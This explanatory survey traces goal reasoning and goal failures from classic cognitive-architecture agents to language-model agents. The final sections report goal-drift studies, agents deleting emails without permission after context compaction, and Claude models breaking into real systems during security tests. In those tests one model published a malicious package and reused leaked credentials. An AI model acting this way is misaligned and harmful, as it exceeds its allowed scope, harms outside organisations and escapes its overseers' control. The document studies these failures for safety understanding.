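ARTUE and ICARUS consider every goal their rules produce. This takes little time with only a few rules, but an agent with many concerns could spend most of its time deciding what to do. Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman analysed this problem in *A Study of Motive Processing and Attention* (1993), using the example of a robot nursemaid looking after robot babies that could fall into ditches or run out of battery power. While the nursemaid is deciding how to help one baby, another may get into trouble.

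In their design, simple processes constantly generate new motives, such as getting a baby away from a ditch. Each motive has a level of insistence, a quick estimate of how important and urgent it is. A filter lets a motive through to the deliberating part of the agent only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. The agent can raise the threshold when it is doing something delicate.

Like Bratman and colleagues' filter, this one has to be rough, but it blocks motives that don't seem pressing enough, whereas theirs blocks options that conflict with existing plans.

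If the threshold is too high, the nursemaid may finish a routine job while a baby falls into a ditch. If it is too low, minor concerns keep interrupting the nursemaid, which may never finish helping anyone. The Soar agent that had to start counting again after every message had a similar problem.

A sensible threshold doesn't help if the estimate of insistence is wrong. The nursemaid might decide that a baby can wait, but then the same motive might pass the filter again a moment later. Sloman and colleagues used the term "perturbance" for this loss of control over attention, and thought it helped explain human states such as grief. They mainly analyzed possible designs, so they identified ways to fail but didn't measure how often those failures happen.

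### An agent that monitors its own reasoning

ARTUE checks whether the world has behaved as expected. Michael Cox and colleagues' MIDCA architecture can also check its own reasoning. It has one cycle for perceiving, planning and acting, and another that monitors the first. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that the monitoring cycle inspects a record of the agent's reasoning, diagnoses what went wrong and changes the method in use. For instance, if a planner repeatedly failed to produce a plan, the monitoring cycle could switch to another planner.

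MIDCA's developers tested its ordinary goal formation in a version of the blocks world where an arsonist sets blocks on fire. An agent that only reacts to the fires has to keep putting them out, while one that explains how they started can form the goal of catching the arsonist, which removes the cause.

MIDCA can also replace an unachievable goal with a similar one that it can achieve. For example, an agent that runs out of mortar might build a tower without mortar instead. This is more flexible than dropping the goal, but it is unclear how much the agent can change the goal before the result is no longer what its user wanted. Aha notes that learning when to make such changes had received less attention than learning to select goals.

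### Does an agent need a separate part for choosing goals?

In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue that a good planner can do the job of a separate goal component. ARTUE did worse without its goal component, but they aren't convinced this proves that every agent needs one, since an agent designed differently could manage without it.

Their alternative is hindsight optimisation. The planner imagines *N* possible worlds that are consistent with what it has observed so far. For each action *a* it could take next, it calculates

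average cost of a = (1/N) × Σ (cost of a in world i + cost of the best plan that follows in world i)

and takes the action with the lowest average. The agent has no list of goals, only costs for events it should avoid.

McKenney and Ruml tested a planner that controlled a Navy ship protecting four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The penalty was 1 for moving, 40 for losing the Navy ship and 80 for losing a cargo ship, with smaller penalties for damage. The planner simulated 30 possible worlds and looked five moves ahead. In 200 random set-ups, it had lower penalties than ships that followed a fixed patrol or went to help after an attack, and only a planner that could see the submarines did better.

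The ship also started to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal or written a rule for it. Patrolling reduced the expected losses in the imagined worlds.

This weakens the claim that a separate goal component is necessary, but it doesn't show that the planner is better than ARTUE, because McKenney and Ruml didn't run ARTUE on the same task. Their world was also small and didn't change while the ship was planning. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a more recent design that also uses one planning method for everything from forming a goal to revising it after a surprise.

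### How far could the agents depart from their designers' wishes?

People decided which goals each of these agents could adopt, or at least which outcomes counted as losses. Experts wrote ARTUE's goal rules and fixed the intensity of each goal. T-ARTUE learned both from its teacher. In ICARUS, the programmer wrote the goals, their conditions and their default priorities, and people also chose the formula for adjusting those priorities. McKenney and Ruml wrote no goals, but the costs they set determined which outcomes the planner tried to avoid.

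An agent could still depart from its latest orders. ARTUE might abandon a delivery to rescue a crew, and ICARUS's ambulance drove through a red light, both as their designers intended. Unwanted departures were also possible if a rule was wrong or the agent learned an irrelevant condition, as T-ARTUE did with the helicopter.

Learning to select goals doesn't necessarily give an agent more goals to choose from. Yuan and Munoz-Avila (2021), in *Deep Goal Reasoning*, analyse systems in which one neural network selects a goal and another learns to achieve it. The first network selects from a list that stays fixed for the system's lifetime, and changing the list would in principle require retraining that network.

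They also prove that some of these systems cannot complete certain simple tasks reliably. Suppose an agent in a corridor has to visit the right-hand end twice before finishing at the left-hand end. If its choice of goal depends only on where it is, it must make the same choice on both visits to the right-hand end, so it either finishes after one visit or keeps returning forever. To complete the task reliably, it needs a memory of where it has been. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes goal formation in AI agents as still largely domain-specific.

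### Agents that can refuse

According to Aha, most agents that reason about their goals follow an operator's commands whenever the operator is available. Otherwise, they may consider other goals, but only within the limits of what the operator intended. Alexandra Coman and Aha proposed what they called rebel agents, which could also object to a command or reject it while the operator was present.

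Such an agent might know something the operator doesn't, for example that the route ahead is blocked and the plan will fail. It might see that someone is in danger, or object to the command on ethical grounds. Coman and Aha's framework describes the stages of a rebellion and the factors that lead to one. They also considered how an agent could justify its refusal to others. This was mostly a design proposal, and in 2018 Aha's group was still working on demonstrations of its usefulness.

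A later design, *R-HTN* (2026), gives an agent built-in directives, such as staying out of a red zone on a map, as well as tasks from a user. A compliant agent performs its tasks without considering the directives. Other agents respond once they are in the zone, or look several actions ahead to detect whether their plan will take them there. An adaptive agent changes its plan to avoid the zone while still achieving the user's goal.

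These agents can refuse a user, but they do so by following a designer's instructions. Refusing is useful if the user makes a dangerous mistake, but it could make the agent harder to correct if the designer's instructions are wrong. Aha warned that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and called for guarantees that such agents would behave correctly with or without an operator watching.

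### Did any of them seek resources or resist interruption?

There appears to be no published report of ARTUE, MIDCA, ICARUS or the Tactical Battle Manager seeking extra resources or resisting interruption unless its designers had programmed it to. Some agents protected themselves or gathered supplies, but as part of their assigned work. The Tactical Battle Manager, an air-combat agent, had its own safety among its built-in desires and monitored its fuel. In one of Paredes and Ruml's tests, a harvester collected food because each delivery earned it 50 points. When a human pilot gave the Tactical Battle Manager a command, its goal manager changed the goal, as designed.

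This is weak evidence about more capable agents. To resist being switched off, an agent must be able to predict that someone will switch it off, recognise that this would keep it from achieving its goal, and have an action that could prevent it. ARTUE's actions were orders to ships and aircraft in a training simulator. It had no action for disabling an operator's controls or obtaining another computer, so the fact that it did neither is very little evidence of what it would have done with those options. The tests were also short and were meant to measure task performance.

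An agent that can write programs or work out new actions is less limited by what its designers foresaw. It might find that more resources, or more time before anyone interrupts it, would help it achieve an ordinary goal. In a small and harmless example of this, the patrolling ship's planner found a useful activity that nobody had specified.

The Navy ship's costs could also lead it to protect itself so that it can continue its task. Suppose it can save a cargo ship only by being destroyed. Ignoring any earlier damage, the sacrifice costs 40, while letting the cargo ship sink costs 80. But if losing the Navy ship would let submarines sink another cargo ship within the next five moves, the sacrifice costs 40 + 80 = 120, and the planner should save the Navy ship. With only one move left, the planner should choose the sacrifice, as McKenney and Ruml intended.

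## How did these agents perform outside the laboratory?

Most of the agents described so far ran in tests their own designers had set up, some of which lasted only minutes. Three systems are documented doing more demanding work. TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots flew in military exercises alongside people, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) handled faults in a simulated Space Shuttle, and NASA's Remote Agent, the only one of the three to command a real vehicle, took control of a spacecraft in flight.

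### Two days of simulated war

TacAir-Soar's largest test was a 1997 military training exercise called the Synthetic Theater of War (STOW). Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, report that the exercise ran for 48 hours without a break and that TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in it. They write that the system could fly most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft.

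Simulated forces of the time usually relied on a person for decisions that needed judgement. TacAir-Soar's designers wanted each simulated pilot to make those decisions itself. Once a pilot had its mission, it could fly for hours with little or no help from a human controller. To change the mission, people sent new orders over a simulated radio or data link, as they would to a human pilot.

The goal stack connected each small action to the mission. In an example from Wray and Laird, a pilot turns to a new heading in order to get closer to an enemy aircraft, gets closer in order to attack it, attacks in order to complete an interception, and intercepts because its mission is to patrol the area. That chain has five levels, and the stacks sometimes grew to more than ten.

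As with the Soar agents that ran for 30 days, the 48-hour run is better evidence of the software's stability than of whether the pilots stayed on task. The sponsors' verdict doesn't show whether they did either. In *Program Management of a Complex Simulation Program*, Dehncke and Brooks, STOW's programme manager and business manager, call it a success and the largest training simulation of its kind, but acknowledge that writing from the government's side gives them a bias. The programme had a budget of over $175 million and some 50 teams of contractors, so TacAir-Soar was only one part of what they were judging.

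### Too busy fighting to bomb the target

A smaller exercise in July 1998, RoadRunner '98, showed more about how missions failed. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes this five-day exercise for American fighter crews. TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties (flights by single aircraft). For the first time, its pilots flew as friendly forces close to people in flight simulators.

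The TacAir-Soar pilots' main jobs were attacking air defences and bombing enemy airfields. They were to meet the human pilots at a set place and time, then fly in together at an agreed speed. Escorts would protect them from enemy fighters.

The plan stopped working once the aircraft entered enemy territory. When the escorts failed to keep enemy fighters away, the TacAir-Soar pilots had to abandon their missions and defend themselves. If this happened to the aircraft sent to attack the air defences, those defences would probably destroy the bombers that followed. The airfield would then still be working and would have to be attacked again, and more enemy fighters could take off to harass the aircraft flying home.

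During the first two days, TacAir-Soar shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues were pleased with the flying but recognised that the high count was bad for the exercise, because the agents were too busy chasing enemy aircraft to do their own jobs. By the third day, the two groups were about equal. By the end of the week, the trainees were protecting the TacAir-Soar aircraft well enough for them to reach their targets almost every time.

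Nielsen and colleagues credit this improvement to the trainees and mention no change to the agents. The agents still remembered their missions. Defending the aircraft was reasonable each time an enemy appeared, but enough of these interruptions can use up a whole mission. Messages are much safer to ignore than missiles, but the Soar agent that had to start counting again after every message failed in a similar way.

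An agent's success rate in such an exercise therefore depends partly on those it works with. TacAir-Soar would have looked easily distracted if the Air Force had tested it only on the first two days, and very reliable if the test had covered only the last day. Nielsen and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 sorties reached their targets, so it is hard to be more exact.

The researchers also report that a human pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance until a controller corrected him. They offer this as evidence that TacAir-Soar was hard to tell from a person, but it shows only that the agent flew plausibly enough to fool one confused pilot for a short time. In the close view that the simulators gave, the researchers noticed jerky corrections in the agents' flying.

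### Orders by radio

Coyote '98, a demonstration for industry and government at the same Air Force laboratory, tested how well people could direct the agents by voice. Software turned a controller's speech into text messages, sent them over the simulated radio and read the replies aloud. TacAir-Soar could not understand arbitrary instructions, but military pilots already use a small set of standard phrases, which made the problem much easier. A new pilot needed about five minutes of training in the vocabulary to lead a simulated wingman into combat.

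One agent, flying as wingman to a human pilot, followed military procedure more strictly than the pilot expected. The pilot's instructions had been imprecise, and the agent had flown out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the message, asked the pilot to authenticate it with a code, and kept flying in the same direction. Military procedure required this check for orders from an unknown source. As soon as the pilot gave the right code, the agent turned and rejoined the formation.

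Nielsen and colleagues treat this as a funny incident, and no harm came of it. But the agent disobeyed its rightful commander because it was following a rule its designers had given it. The same rule would have protected it from an enemy imitating the commander's voice. A designer who wants an agent to be both easy to redirect and hard to hijack has to accept some delay of this kind.

Elsewhere in the demonstration, TacAir-Soar aircraft broke off two final attacks because simulated weather hid the target. In another test, an experimental program from Lockheed Martin replaced the human controllers and directed 40 TacAir-Soar aircraft using the same radio messages. This worked because the program only had to give general directions, while the TacAir-Soar pilots handled the combat.

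The report warrants caution because Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, who wrote it, all had reasons to present the system well. Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, the company founded to bring TacAir-Soar into military use. Smoot, working for a contractor, managed the work with simulated forces at the laboratory, and Dennison had advised the Air Force headquarters office that co-sponsored both events. The report also openly promotes the system in places. These interests make the admission that the agents neglected their missions more believable. The claims of success are harder to judge, since Coyote was an event for showing technology at its best.

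### Faults on a simulated Shuttle

Of the BDI systems, OASIS came closest to real operations. This prototype for Sydney airport had up to 70 or 80 agents, one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind. According to *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the system only advised the human controllers and warned them when an aircraft deviated from the planned sequence. Rao and Georgeff write that it was receiving live radar data in a trial alongside the existing system, but they report no results from the trial.

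The Shuttle work was less realistic, but its developers described the agent's behaviour in much more detail. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the small jets that control which way the Shuttle points. NASA's manuals contained procedures for leaks, stuck valves and other faults in this equipment. The developers turned these procedures into plans for PRS and tested the system on a simulator they had built.

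One copy of PRS followed the procedures from the manuals. A second copy checked the sensors and, when a valve had to move, asked an astronaut to turn the switch.

Even closing one valve created several tasks. The valve took about two seconds to move, and during that time its indicator disagreed with the switch and then showed a warning pattern. Either sign could mean a fault, so PRS started a separate task to investigate each. Both tasks first waited to see whether the problem would disappear. If the warning pattern was still there after ten seconds, PRS alerted the astronaut. Otherwise it dropped the task. PRS could therefore check for faults without interrupting the original request.

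A more dangerous case involved a broken pressure sensor. The tank's true pressure was 245 psi (pounds per square inch), but one of its two sensors had jammed at 170, which set off a low-pressure alarm. Two things then happened at about the same time:

1. The copy of PRS that followed the manuals asked for the tank's pressure, to check whether the alarm was genuine.
2. The copy that watched the sensors noticed that they disagreed, and started a task to find out which was wrong.

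If the second copy had answered the request first, it would have averaged the two readings and reported 207 psi, which was not the tank's actual pressure. Each task was correct on its own, but they had to be done in the right order. The developers therefore marked certain plans as safety plans, which PRS always carried out first. PRS identified the broken sensor, reported 245 psi and concluded that the alarm was false.

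This remedy is much simpler than the summaries of effects that Thangarajah and colleagues later proposed for detecting conflicts. It worked here because the designers knew beforehand which tasks had to come first. Georgeff and Ingrand say only that it was sufficient for the examples they had considered.

PRS also handled a failed pressure regulator. It had the astronaut open a second supply line, but it could not yet hand control of that line to the Shuttle's computers. They would shut the valve again if the pressure was still above 300 psi. PRS postponed this last step, worked on other things, and came back to it when the pressure had fallen.

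Georgeff and Ingrand probably overstate how severe their experiments were when they call them a "severe and positive test". They built both the agent and the simulator, chose the faults, and don't say how many runs they made or how many went wrong. The report is good evidence that PRS could manage several related tasks in the cases they describe. They say critical research problems had to be solved before the system would be reliable enough for real space operations, and they planned further tests on NASA's own Shuttle simulators. NASA had a related project, *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, to evaluate PRS on faults in the Shuttle's robot arm.

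### An agent in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999, a goal-directed control system called Remote Agent ran NASA's Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to test new technology. Its designers did not intend it as a model of human thought, but it belongs here because it had to do much the same job as a cognitive architecture. It received goals, worked out the steps, carried them out and dealt with problems on the way.

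Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned the mission team's general goals into a detailed schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the equipment's behaviour with a model of how it should work, and looked for a way to recover when something failed.

Operators could choose how much freedom to give Remote Agent. They could still send immediate commands if needed, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues). But nobody could check a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, as *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) points out. Distance also made close supervision difficult. The spacecraft was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA, so a radio signal took over five minutes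 to arrive, and a question and its answer took almost eleven.

Remote Agent took over at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The team had prepared some simulated faults for it. In the first, the camera appeared to be stuck on. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which helped to build the system, explains that a camera that won't turn off uses power other equipment may need. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use.

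At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the run, the team noticed that Remote Agent had failed to shut down the ion engine. According to a JPL statement in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), parts of the software were still working, but the part that issued commands had stopped.

### The fault that testing missed

The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act in an unlucky order. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the same processor. The trouble arose between two of them, roughly as follows:

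1. The first thread checks whether a certain event has happened. It hasn't, so the thread prepares to sleep until it hears of the event.
2. Before it falls asleep, the second thread takes its turn and announces the event. No thread is waiting yet, so the announcement has no effect.
3. The first thread falls asleep and waits for an announcement that has already been made.
4. The second thread waits for the first to respond, which it never does.

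Programmers call this a deadlock. They usually prevent it by protecting the check and the start of the wait, so that no other thread can act between them. Remote Agent's programmers had left out this protection in one place. The agent's goals and plan were right, and the plan still included shutting down the engine, but nothing was left running that could send the command.

In tests on the ground, the two threads had gone through these steps thousands of times, and the unlucky order had never come up. Such tests are less reassuring than they seem. If the chance of a deadlock is *p* each time, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is

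(1 − p)^n

If the fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each attempt, the programmers could watch 3,000 attempts and still have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it. Timing can also differ between a computer on the ground and one on a spacecraft, so the fault may be more or less likely in flight than in testing.

About two years before the flight, NASA researchers examined part of Remote Agent with a model checker, a program that works through the possible orders in which threads can act instead of waiting for a bad one to occur. One of the errors they found had the same form as the one that later stopped the experiment, but the same mistake remained elsewhere in the software.

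After the deadlock in flight, some researchers tried to find its cause without contact with the team that was debugging it. They picked out a suspicious piece of code by reading it, built a simplified model of it, and used a model checker to find a fault, which turned out to be the one that had caused the deadlock. This is good evidence that the method could have found the error before launch, although the researchers had the advantage of knowing there was a deadlock to look for.

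The flight team also identified the problem quickly and worked around it. On Friday 21 May, they gave Remote Agent control again for a second experiment with more simulated faults. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reactivated it. When a sensor gave a false reading, Remote Agent correctly traced the fault to the sensor and not the device it was monitoring.

A week later, a JPL report in SpaceDaily, *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* (1999), announced that the experiment had met 100 per cent of its objectives. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, so the team could still finish the list on Friday after a deadlock on the second day, but finishing it did not measure reliability. Remote Agent ran for about two days in total and stopped once, which is far too little running to estimate how often it would stop on a longer mission. Its own team had also selected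 the faults it handled. JPL's account of the deadlock is more trustworthy than its report of success, because JPL published the news of the deadlock within about a day, while the experiment was still in trouble.

### What kept the agents on task

The three systems relied on similar safeguards, though in different proportions.

| | TacAir-Soar | PRS on the Shuttle | Remote Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
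| Where its goals came from | Mission orders, which people could change by radio | Alarms and faults that the manuals covered | General goals from the mission team |
| How it chose its steps | Rules based on military doctrine | Procedures from the manuals | Its own plans, based on a model of the spacecraft |
| What it could do | Fly, use weapons and talk on the radio | Read sensors, give warnings and ask for valves to be moved | Send commands to the spacecraft's equipment |
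| What people did during the run | Gave new orders and flew alongside it | Turned the switches | Watched from Earth and stepped in after the deadlock |

Written doctrine probably did the most to keep TacAir-Soar and PRS on task. Military pilots and astronauts already had detailed instructions for most situations, so the programmers could copy good decisions that others had worked out over many years. TacAir-Soar's developers linked the rules to the documents and interviews behind them, which let an expert check why a simulated pilot had acted as it did. An agent for a job without such manuals would have had much less guidance. Doctrine also has to cover conflicts between its own instructions, and RoadRunner exposed one between defending the aircraft and reaching the target.

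Restricting an agent's actions limits the damage it can do but doesn't make it more likely to finish its job. PRS could not open the wrong valve unless an astronaut agreed to turn the switch. This would have offered little protection if the astronaut had done whatever PRS asked, and the simulator tests did not measure how often a person would catch a bad request.

People also did a lot of work between runs. The managers of TacAir-Soar's later exercises attended the debriefings and asked pilots what the agents should do differently. Rao and Georgeff report that in one air-combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics took two months when they were written as Fortran rules and less than a day once they were written as BDI plans. An agent that people can correct in a day will probably behave better after a year than one that takes two months to correct, even if both start with the same faults.

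None of these safeguards could have prevented the deadlock on Deep Space 1, because it happened below the level of goals and plans. Livingstone was designed to diagnose the spacecraft's equipment, and the equipment was working, including the engine, which was following its last command. The people on the ground noticed the problem because they knew when the engine was supposed to stop.

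## Do today's language-model agents fail in the same ways?

TacAir-Soar's pilots relied on thousands of rules that programmers had written. An agent built on a language model needs few or none, because the model learned to do many kinds of task during training, from text and from practice. The software around the model puts the user's instruction in the context, the text the model reads before it chooses each step. The model writes reasoning and a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the context as the agent's working state, since it also holds constraints, progress and unfinished subgoals. A subgoal may be a line in a to-do list, a sentence in the model's reasoning, or a task that the model hands to another agent. Often only the model's own judgement brings it back from a subgoal to the larger goal.

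Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with modern agents and found that many of the old mechanisms had reappeared, often because developers had reinvented them. But none of the modern systems they reviewed had Soar's full sequence of impasse, substate and chunking.

Even so, these agents can do far more than the older ones could. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that the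 human times are for someone new to the project, and that most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

### Repeated work and too much delegation

AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program in which a language model set itself tasks and carried them out, became known for repeating the same steps without finishing. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that early versions of its research system had created 50 subagents for simple questions and searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Neither account gives a measured rate, so they are evidence that these faults occurred but not of how common they were.

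Language-model agents can keep taking steps without making progress, but the cause differs from that of runaway subgoaling in Soar, where substates piled up because the agent had no operator to select. A language model can always write another plausible step, so it never reaches an impasse, and the basic loop doesn't check whether the last five steps achieved anything.

Repetition now seems to be one of the easier faults to correct. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups repetitive actions with simple errors as easy to fix, and contrasts them with goal drift, which develops through steps that each look reasonable. However, agents can still do redundant work when their goal changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites tests by Rana and colleagues that changed the objective partway through a conversation.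 Agents could have a high success rate and still adapt slowly or do much redundant work.

On long tasks, agents can also fail to make progress in a less obvious way. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks. It concludes that the difficulty lies in keeping the work productive and turning partial solutions into finished ones, as well as in reasoning about each step.

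### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test in which an agent manages an investment fund and has one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget and buys or sells shares. News articles and emails put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal, such as higher profits, but contain no order to switch.

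The researchers scored drift by comparing the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable companies with the share in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

They tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each condition. After 30 quarters, agents with a plainly worded emissions goal averaged scores of 0.25 to 0.37, and those with a profit goal averaged 0.51 to 0.93. The two most capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Instructing agents more firmly that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model.

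A second test worked like a small goal stack. To help it reduce emissions, its original goal, the agent first had to pursue profits until the fund reached a set size, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

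The agents were worse at undoing what they had done in the first phase than at buying the right shares afterwards. Some kept shares in polluting companies that they had bought for profit, although their instructions said to sell them. Similarly, Wray and Laird's cook leaves the stove on after dropping the subgoal of cooking.

Models of human memory suggest that a goal fades with time, so Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instruction caused the drift. They replaced the whole first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the history with nonsense replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating the many examples of their own past behaviour instead of following the original goal, even though they could still read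 it. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters, drift scores stayed at zero, apart from small fluctuations, for every model except the older GPT-4o mini. They used an even more explicit instruction than the earlier study, which may explain some of the improvement, but GPT-4o mini drifted under the same instruction.

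They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had a newer model take over with that history in its context. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B usually continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini and Claude that write out their reasoning before acting typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The problem of unsold shares also came back in a related test, where newer models spent new money correctly but kept what GPT-4o mini had bought.

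This matters in practice because one agent often continues another's work. Still, each result comes from ten runs of one artificial task, and a test in a simulated hospital emergency room showed that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Under plain pressure, leading models drift much less than the models of 2024 did, but it would be rash to conclude that they no longer drift.

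### Changed instructions and lost rules

Sometimes an agent should abandon its original goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the standing instruction to lowering emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. Claude with written reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. No message announced the change, but unlike a BDI agent that hasn't been told of its owner's new goal, these agents had the new goal in their context at every step.

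More often, an agent loses part of its instructions because its context is full. The software then has the model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before the summary, but in 30 of them it did so afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue".

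The summary kept the user's condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 agents that lost it, 28 deleted emails (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 that still had it (8 per cent). Losing the condition therefore explains most of the deletions. The loss was hard to notice because the agents still had the task itself.

Wang and colleagues also planted conditions of this kind in long conversations, research sessions and tool-using tasks. The summaries kept only 17 per cent of the conditions on average. Most of the models that wrote them were fairly small, so leading models may keep more.

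Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on tasks that can take hours. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no adapting existing code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the software gave the models an explicit instruction to preserve constraints. Each summary starts from the one before, so a rule missing from one can't be recovered in the next.

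Task scores mostly held up because the agents' work was in files they could reread. A lasting record helped Cooper's model of mental arithmetic in the same way. But the rules existed only in the context, so the agents could not recover them by rereading the files.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions overall. They lost 6 per cent of those about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps the information required to continue the task, which doesn't include what the model must not do.

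Agents can also stop obeying a prohibition while its full text is still available to them. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. The models obeyed prohibitions 73 per cent of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation, but only 33 per cent at the sixteenth. They obeyed instructions to do something 100 per cent of the time. An agent that has to date every reply adds a new example of the rule to its context each time, which in ACT-R's terms is rehearsal. Obeying a rule never to mention prices adds no such example.

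### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and left it connected to the internet. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

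Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's case the most serious. The model read that someone at the target company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It decided to publish malicious code there under that name and wait for the target to install it.

The plan then produced a long chain of subgoals. To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address. To get an email address, it looked for a phone number, and to pay for the number it looked for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The model had settled on the plan by action 69 but did not publish the package until about action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model was preparing another malicious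 package when the session ran out of time, after 1,881 actions.

This resembles means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver, since each subgoal was a step towards the one above. The chain was only about six goals deep, so Soar's limit of 23 would not have stopped it. A depth limit cannot detect that a subgoal has become absurd or harmful.

Mythos 5 usually wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. The machines it started on had been simulated, and it carried that assumption over to real ones. An outdated assumption could also mislead a Soar agent, but usually because no rule connected the assumption to the fact that had changed. Mythos 5 had the evidence in its context and explained it away. For example, when security scanners installed its code, it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which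 judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real alongside only 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When the model was about to commit to the plan, stronger evidence that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, roughly as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet kept it from uploading the code by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

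In another set of replays, a message told the model to stay within the systems named in its task. How well this worked depended on how recently the message had arrived.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of an instruction it had just received, which fits Arike and colleagues' suggestion that agents imitate their past behaviour.

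Another incident involved an unreleased research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. A single-minded BDI agent would have dropped the goal once it believed the target was gone for good, but the research model looked for the target elsewhere. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed copy, and broke into neighbouring systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model scanned about 9,000 possible targets.

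The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this may have been luck. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, about half the replays would still be running after 120 actions. If the decisions were not independent, some replays might never stop.

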